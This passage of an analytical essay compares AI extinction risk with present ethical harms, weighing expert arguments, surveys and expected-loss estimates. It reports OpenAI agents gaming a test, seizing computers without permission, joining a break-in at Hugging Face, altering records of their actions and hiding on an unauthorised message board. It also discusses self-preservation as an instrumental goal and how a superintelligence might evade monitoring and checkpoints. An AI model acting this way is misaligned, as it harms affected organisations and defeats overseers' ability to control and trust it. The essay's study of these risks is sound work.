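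The objection about measurement resembles the one in the ITWeb column and has a similar answer. The argument for danger depends only on particular abilities, such as planning, hacking and persuading, which researchers can measure separately. Improvement will presumably level off, but it could do so far above human ability, as it has in chess.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more specific reason to expect little room to improve on human performance. They argue that chess is unusual because fast calculation helps so much. In many other tasks, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and trained people are already close to the limit. For instance, nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, however intelligent they are. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events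 such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The second prediction now looks less likely to hold. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people often give to charity willingly, a point they had made about an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Persuading someone to donate part of £1 is also very different from persuading an engineer to leave a dangerous system running. But the AI raised more mainly because it wrote more and wrote faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected speed to matter in few real tasks.

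A system that can't forecast the weather a year ahead could still be dangerous if it were better than the people responsible for it at finding ways around their controls.

### Would it have the wrong goals?

The second step has the most evidence. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The American hospital software did something similar when it looked for patients who would cost a lot, although the hospitals wanted the sickest ones. OpenAI's agents also pursued a high score on a test in ways OpenAI did not want.

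In all the real cases, people eventually corrected the system or could have. That the problem would persist in a far more able system is conjecture, and more ability might even help. A good language model can interpret "find the sickest patients" correctly, which the hospital software did not. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe a superintelligent system would disregard values such as not killing people.

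A system can understand what people want and still not act on it, just as a con artist understands his victim's wishes very well but doesn't serve them. At least one of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it had no permission.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that seems to serve their purpose, and if they reward the wrong thing, the system becomes good at the wrong thing. This argument for danger doesn't require AI to spontaneously develop goals of its own and decide that humanity is a nuisance, an idea the *Persuasion* essay dismisses as preposterous.

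Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) warns less about the most intelligent systems than about incomplete ones with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure. Its author, a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paper clips as it can and ends up turning the whole Earth into them. The warning is sensible, but the example doesn't fit it, because a system that could do this would have enormous ability as well as a narrow goal.

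The third step is partly a matter of logic. Very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, which Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*. Swoboda and colleagues list these sub-goals as self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and protecting one's goals from change. A system that manages a hospital's supplies can't do its job while switched off, and it could usually do it better with a bigger budget.

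Perseverance stops when its wheels slip, which is a harmless version of the first sub-goal, since a stuck rover can't reach its next waypoint. Engineers wrote that rule, and the rover can't make plans about the engineers. OpenAI's agents went further and took control of computers they had no permission to use. But nobody knows how far a more able system would take such behaviour. Most people could achieve more with more money, but few rob banks to get it. Extra resources are useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that a system would pursue them in spite of everything its developers had trained it to respect.

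### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing. They think the argument goes wrong by equating ability with *power*, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A system might design an excellent power station but have no means of building it. On their account, people lose control of AI only if greater ability gives it more power and that power then puts it beyond human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop greater ability from bringing more power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, the effort to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep able systems from becoming powerful.

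The physician John Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that a mind with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, so the danger comes from what it is connected to, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in two years. Sotos thinks Stalin could not have done the same in Switzerland.

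Sotos then estimates how much risk a superintelligence would add to a world where people can already destroy civilisation. Suppose that *N* people can do so, and that each has a probability *P* of doing it in any year. The time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

ln(0.5) ÷ [*N* × ln(1 − *P*)] years.

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a probability of one in a million, this time is 231 years. Adding one more person or machine with the same probability shortens it by only 28 days. If 30,000 people have the ability, the time is 23 years, and adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

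This result depends on the machine being no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with about 50,000 extra biologists. Adding them to the original 3,000 cuts the time from 231 years to about 13. Sotos answers that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than a machine that wants to kill everyone, and will come sooner. That may be true, but the machine would matter a great deal if it came first. His argument is a good reason to secure laboratories and weapons, but it gives little support for calling superintelligence unimportant.

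Computer security and engineering already offer ways to limit a system's power. Developers can give it only the access it needs, monitor what it does, stop it automatically when something unusual happens, and make its actions reversible. They can also use a simpler, more reliable program to check a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve every action, because they expect that the reviewer would approve actions without scrutiny or that the company would lose business to a competitor that skips the review.

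In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology said that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Events in the summer of 2026 both supported and weakened this view. OpenAI didn't need a scientific breakthrough, because it already had software that could have warned it about its agents, but it wasn't using that software on the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to encourage good control. Waymo, known as the most cautious self-driving car company, did better than its careless rivals Cruise and Uber. But they admit that companies neglect safety when other people suffer the harm, as in the early days of steamboats and mining, and they want regulation to correct this. Their analysis leaves out military AI. This is a large omission because armed forces compete fiercely and own the most dangerous equipment, and the false report about the Chinese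 ship came from the military.

Their later work puts more emphasis on politics. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight Institute in May 2026, argues for making society more resilient instead of taking extraordinary measures such as restricting which models companies can release. They acknowledge in it that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Two months later Narayanan told an audience in Seoul that preventing irresponsible use would take "a lot of hard work". He thinks a world where AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI's goals were the right ones.

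Others doubt that people will keep the power. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, and argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Clark (2025) introduced *Control Inversion* in *Import AI 435* with the claim that AI will ultimately absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. People could also lose power without a system seizing it, by handing over one useful task at a time.

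Narayanan responds that people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone. The medical evidence is mixed. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with software than without it, but GPT-4 alone did better on written cases than doctors using it.

### Would people have time to stop it?

Richards and colleagues mainly object to the later steps. Before AI could do without people, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power plants, chip factories and data centres, and lay the internet cables. Robots are improving far more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and each major advance would give people a chance to intervene, as would the decision to give AI control of weapons. Until machines can do all this work, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.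 The Live Science article makes a similar point about electricity, cooling and chips, and adds that in most situations people could stop a hostile system by cutting its power.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and copy itself onto many computers. Preventing its development is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to act. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

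This reply overestimates the system. Superintelligence by definition exceeds human ability, but that doesn't make every plan feasible. Sotos notes that a plan might require seven billion doses of a deadly virus, which would take time to produce however clever the planner was, and people could use that time to respond. He also mentions that snakes, which have tiny brains, kill about 100,000 people a year, so superior intelligence doesn't guarantee safety even against a much simpler opponent.

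The argument from dependence has a different weakness. If a system would keep people alive because it needs electricity, it is already acting to preserve itself, as predicted in the third step, and would have the same reason to stop people from switching it off. It also wouldn't have to leave people in charge just because it depended on them. A farmer depends on his cows and keeps them alive, but he still controls them.

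Evidence on the fourth step, resistance to correction, is thin because Swoboda and colleagues infer it from the earlier steps rather than from tests. Some of OpenAI's agents altered records of what they had done, but they couldn't prevent the company from stopping them. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were using an unauthorised message board, although it had the right to inspect the computers they ran on. That delay bears on a question from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice a dangerous AI and turn off the computers.

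Richards and colleagues propose countering manipulation by teaching people to recognise it and building software to detect it, as companies already do for fraudulent emails. That would be useful, but participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments were bad at telling when an AI had made false claims.

The record on pauses has improved since Swoboda and colleagues wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, so a checkpoint can make a company stop. But they halted it after their models had already broken into other organisations, and waiting for an accident works only if people can still stop the work afterwards.

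### Could the same ability save humanity?

The *Persuasion* essay suggests that the claim becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity." AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help researchers develop a vaccine against that virus or a natural one. It might help prevent an asteroid strike or slow climate change. Banning advanced AI to avoid one disaster could leave people without the means to prevent several others.

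Dafoe and Russell had already answered a similar argument in 2016. They pointed out that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns have not forgotten that power stations produce electricity, and that the promise of cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying meltdowns. A superintelligence would also have to do what people wanted before it could reliably save them, so most of the benefits depend on solving the control problem first.

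Delay also has risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other disasters have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending civilisation, and that a trustworthy superintelligence would halve it. Waiting ten years would add about half a percentage point of risk. That would clearly be worth it if the extra safety work reduced the chance of permanently losing control from 5% to 2%, but would do more harm than good if the work reduced it only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

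The vaccine example also depends on defence keeping up with attack. Narayanan points out that medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of people, and intelligence alone can't remove that delay. Someone releasing a virus doesn't need to run trials first. Defenders of computer networks have the same problem when they find a flaw quickly but take months to fix it everywhere.

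Some of the benefits don't require a general system. Newport notes that the AI used to study proteins and to drive cars has little to do with large language models. The Live Science article recommends more specialised systems of this kind, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the weather model WeatherNext 3. Their performance is easier to measure, and they can't take up other tasks. But general systems have advantages too. Claude planned a route on Mars although nobody had built it specifically to drive rovers.

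### What scans and rovers can tell us

Several conditions limited the harm from software used for medical scans and Mars rovers. A general system better than people at most tasks would not automatically meet those conditions, so the benefits in those cases don't show that more able software will also be beneficial.

| Condition | Breast screening | Perseverance | A general system better than people at most tasks |
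|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | The software scores and marks images | Software plans a route or steers along it | Only if people restrict it |
| Checkable output | Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal mistakes | Engineers test routes on a virtual rover | For some work, such as proofs and short programs |
| Human decision | A radiologist decides whom to recall | Engineers approve the route but not each turn | Possible, but slow |
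| Recoverable error | A mistake can harm a patient, but doctors can change the method | The rover can usually stop and wait for help | Not if the system can prevent correction |

Claude's drives on Mars show that people can use a general system within narrow bounds. But those bounds depend on the people who set them and on the system being unable to get around them, and a more capable system would be better at evading them.

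Checking becomes harder because there is more to review and because some work is much harder to judge than to produce. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the reviews need 21 people working eight-hour days. An engineer can test a rover's route in an hour or a day, but the faults in a plan for a country's economy may not appear for ten years, and by then many other things will have changed. Narayanan expects more and more human work to consist of evaluating what AI produces, which would help only if people stay good enough at evaluating it.

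He also says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running automatically. The earlier cases fit this rule. Claude was general and its work on Mars had high stakes, so engineers checked it. In the Spanish screening study, software cleared low-risk scans with no radiologist, but that software was narrow. Narayanan bases the rule on the poor reliability of current agents, which is part of why people are still in charge. As agents become more reliable, companies will have less reason to keep a person involved, even though a rare mistake by a more powerful system could do more damage.

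The last condition matters most. If software misses a woman's cancer, she may not recover, but her doctors can still investigate the error and protect other patients. NASA can change a rover's instructions after a bad drive. People can learn from these errors because the software cannot stop them, and the same would be true of a less able general system. If a system could prevent its own correction, people might have no further chance to learn from its errors after the first serious one.

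## How the two dangers compare, and whether they compete for attention

People can investigate an unjust benefits system and compensate its victims, but nobody could reverse human extinction. Anyone comparing the two dangers therefore has to do it in advance, with numbers that are partly guesses.

### An expected-loss example

Suppose that ethical harms from AI kill 100,000 people a year for ten years, and that AI might also kill all 8 billion people alive during that time. These figures are invented. Nobody counts deaths caused by AI, and the figures leave out nonfatal harm, such as the debts of the Dutch parents.

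If the ethical harms cause 1 million deaths and extinction would cause 8 billion, the two expected losses are equal when the probability of extinction is 1 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0125% (1 in 8,000). At any higher probability, extinction is the larger expected loss.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths from extinction | Compared with 1 million deaths from ethical harm |
|---|---|---|
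| 0.001% | 80,000 | 8% as many |
| 0.0125% | 1 million | Equal |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8 times as many |
| 1% | 80 million | 80 times as many |
| 10% | 800 million | 800 times as many |

If ethical harms cost ten times as many lives, the threshold would still be only 1 in 800.

Spending money on the larger loss does not necessarily do more good. A programme that prevented a tenth of the ethical harm would save 100,000 lives, and work on extinction would do as much good if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 80,000. Nobody could tell whether a project had achieved so small a reduction, whereas an auditor can at least count the people a benefits office has wrongly accused.

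### Objections to the calculation

There is no agreed way to estimate the probability of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known researchers and executives, from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). With LeCun's figure, ethical harm is the larger loss in the example. Every other figure on the list is at least 10%, which makes the loss from extinction at least 800 times as large as the loss from ethical harm. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include a permanent loss of power. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "Nobody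 knows how to estimate it".

One reply is that people can't avoid the choice by refusing to estimate. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is acting as if the probability were negligible, and it only has to judge whether the probability is above or below about 1 in 8,000. This is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, because no data can show that they are wrong.

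A different worry is that tiny chances of vast losses can outweigh every other concern. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, repeat a common argument that preventing an existential catastrophe is extremely valuable even if the catastrophe is improbable. Suppose someone claims, without evidence, that a laboratory experiment has a one in a billion chance of preventing a million trillion future people from ever existing. The expected loss is a billion lives, so without some limit on this reasoning, stopping the experiment would outrank nearly everything else. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

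Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff would avoid this problem, but any cutoff is arbitrary, and anyone could dismiss a large risk by dividing it into many small ones. A better reply here is that the example counts only people alive now, so a one in a billion chance of killing them all amounts to eight expected deaths, too few to dominate the comparison. The objection is strong against people who rely on very small probabilities or enormous future populations, but much weaker against Hinton, who thinks 10% is reasonable.

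The calculation also leaves out who is wronged. The Dutch parents had a claim against their own government, and a larger hypothetical loss elsewhere doesn't cancel it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection on behalf of poorer countries, criticising wealthy parties in the global North for trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

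Extinction would wrong people too, including everyone in poor countries who had no say in building the AI that killed them. Many duties don't compete with preventing extinction. For example, a tax office can stop discriminating against foreign parents however likely extinction is. Comparing the size of the two dangers can help people decide where to put spare money and effort, but it can't excuse anyone from such a duty.

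### What researchers expect

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered its latest survey in December 2024, and it published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

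Respondents to the general question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 survey. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% could reflect only a modest change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

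The answers also vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a survey of the same date, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair complaint about the number, but it matters less for the comparison with ethical harm, because even 1% is 80 times the threshold in the example.

However, these answers can't be used directly in the example, because the question included disempowerment and set no time limit. Suppose, again with invented assumptions, that the 10% is spread evenly over a century and that extinction accounts for only a tenth of it. The chance of extinction in any one decade is then about 0.1%, still eight times the threshold.

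The survey itself gives a reason to distrust such figures. Researchers thought there was an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart and AI Impacts can't fully explain why. If rephrasing a question changes a forecast that much, the extinction estimates may also depend heavily on wording. Nine in ten invitees didn't respond, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

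The same researchers were more often worried about ordinary harms. When considering the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. They were split on the pace of development, with 34% preferring it to be faster and 34% slower.

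O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are, so they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and only 5.3% finished it.

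Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so no single worry could easily dominate. Alignment and control was a separate category with 4%, and some of those people may have had extinction in mind. The two surveys also asked different questions, so a researcher could name misinformation as the main worry in one and give extinction a 10% chance in the other.

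More recent polls also show that researchers worry about both dangers. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

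*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares both kinds of danger on the same scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so this result is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

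### What the public expects

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought people were at least somewhat likely to become unable to control AI. YouGov weights its sample to resemble the population but draws it from a standing panel of volunteers, so the poll has no response rate comparable to those of the researcher surveys.

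"Somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another, so the poll can't supply a probability for the expected-loss example. It also doesn't measure how much people care. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

The choice of sample can matter as much as the wording. Before a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the median audience member chose the 40–60% range. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

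### The distraction argument

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm whether or not the risk is real, because it takes attention away from people AI is hurting now. *Nature* made this charge in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, notes that by then the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

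- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders write laws for future AI rather than for the AI people use now.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms of today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than warnings about extinction. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Google switched off its Gemini image generator when it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, so companies do respond to present harms that damage their brands. California's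 governor signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They also question the second premise, because attention isn't always fixed. Someone who first worries about extinction may later take an interest in biased algorithms. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

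Their strongest point is that the critics have shown a correlation but not that one thing caused the other. Their own evidence has a similar weakness. California passed laws on deepfakes, but it might have passed more if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so Jecker and colleagues' warning about conflicts of interest applies here too.

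### Testing the argument with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ only in subject.

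Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter. If the distraction argument were right, reading about extinction should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's ability to cause these harms by 0.18 points, but the effect in the third was weaker and could have been chance.

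One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. A small distraction effect is possible, but there is no consistent evidence for one.

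In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So the answers to YouGov's question about destroying humanity don't mean that extinction is the public's main worry about AI. The researchers also had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

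### Money and laws

These experiments can't show how talk of extinction affects funding or lawmaking. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same money to both, and a parliament has limited time to debate AI. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while ministers and donors have heard the same warnings for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

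Evidence on funding and laws is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, and search data showing that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. On laws, they cite the Californian bills and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government, however, did concentrate on extreme risks at its 2023 summit, and a House of Lords committee later warned policymakers not to be distracted by exaggerated fears about humanity's survival.

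All this makes it unlikely that talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda altogether, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A better test would follow foundations over several years and compare those that took up existential risk with those that didn't. If the first group cut its grants for work on discrimination or privacy while the second maintained theirs, the critics would have a strong case.

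People who campaign for AI regulation face the choice between the two dangers most directly, because they often have room for only one main message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who mainly want to prevent extinction may be more effective if they talk about unemployment.

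### Ethical harms that add up to a catastrophe

Today's harms might make a later catastrophe more likely, although the expected-loss example and the distraction argument both treat the two dangers as separate. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society over many years, until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

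Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the term *existential risk factor* for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that existing AI can be such a factor by changing who has power and by damaging the information people rely on. A race between states to develop AI might lead them to neglect safety and cooperate less on other dangers. Governments can use facial recognition to watch their citizens more closely. Companies can become hard for governments to regulate, as Australia found in 2021 when Facebook restricted news outlets on its site during a dispute over payments. A mistake like the false report about the Chinese ship could also set off a war between great powers.

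Suppose that ethical harms raise the chance of extinction from any cause by 0.01 percentage points over ten years. That adds 800,000 expected deaths to the 1 million in the example, so the indirect harm is almost as large as the direct harm. The 0.01 figure is invented, like the others in the example, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate the real increase. They describe plausible causal routes, which is useful for knowing where to look, but they don't show how often such harms set off the later steps.

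In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose influence by handing tasks over to AI, even if no AI malfunctions or is hostile. Governments pay attention to people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so because they need workers and customers. If AI does more of people's work, both have less reason to care what people want. A company that no longer needs many workers can still lobby the government.

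The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who are no longer needed will lose power. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence because they vote. Elections and courts might protect everyone else in the same way, but this is much less certain if AI also does most of the work of governing, policing and informing voters.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss what they call the argument from human frailty, which says that if careless and selfish people cause the danger, dealing with ordinary carelessness may be enough to prevent extinction too. On this view, society already has good reasons to make developers more careful and users less gullible, so it needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such work would reduce many serious risks, but someone has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which kinds of carelessness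 could lead to them. Trial and error would also work poorly if a takeover left no second chance.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures, such as independent audits with access to internal records, are worth taking whichever danger one fears more. The researchers who found the bias in the American hospital software had such access. With access to OpenAI's logs, an outside auditor could also have noticed the agents' messages before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the two kinds of audit require different skills, and an auditor hired only to check for discrimination would probably have missed the agents.

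Incident reporting can also help with both. If every benefits office and AI company had to report serious failures to a regulator, the regulator could notice a pattern in failures that each organization had thought were isolated. In the Delphi study, experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave the most responsibility for dealing with them to developers and public authorities, the same groups that would have to report.

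The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the same duty covers both discrimination and a power grid failure. The companies must also test their models for large-scale risks, although they may do the testing themselves.

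The definition covers an incident only if it has led to harm, so an early warning, such as agents reaching the internet without permission but doing no damage, might not qualify. This gap matters more for the extreme danger than for the ordinary one, because a regulator can learn from an unfair decision about a benefit after the harm is done, but would need to hear about near misses before a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
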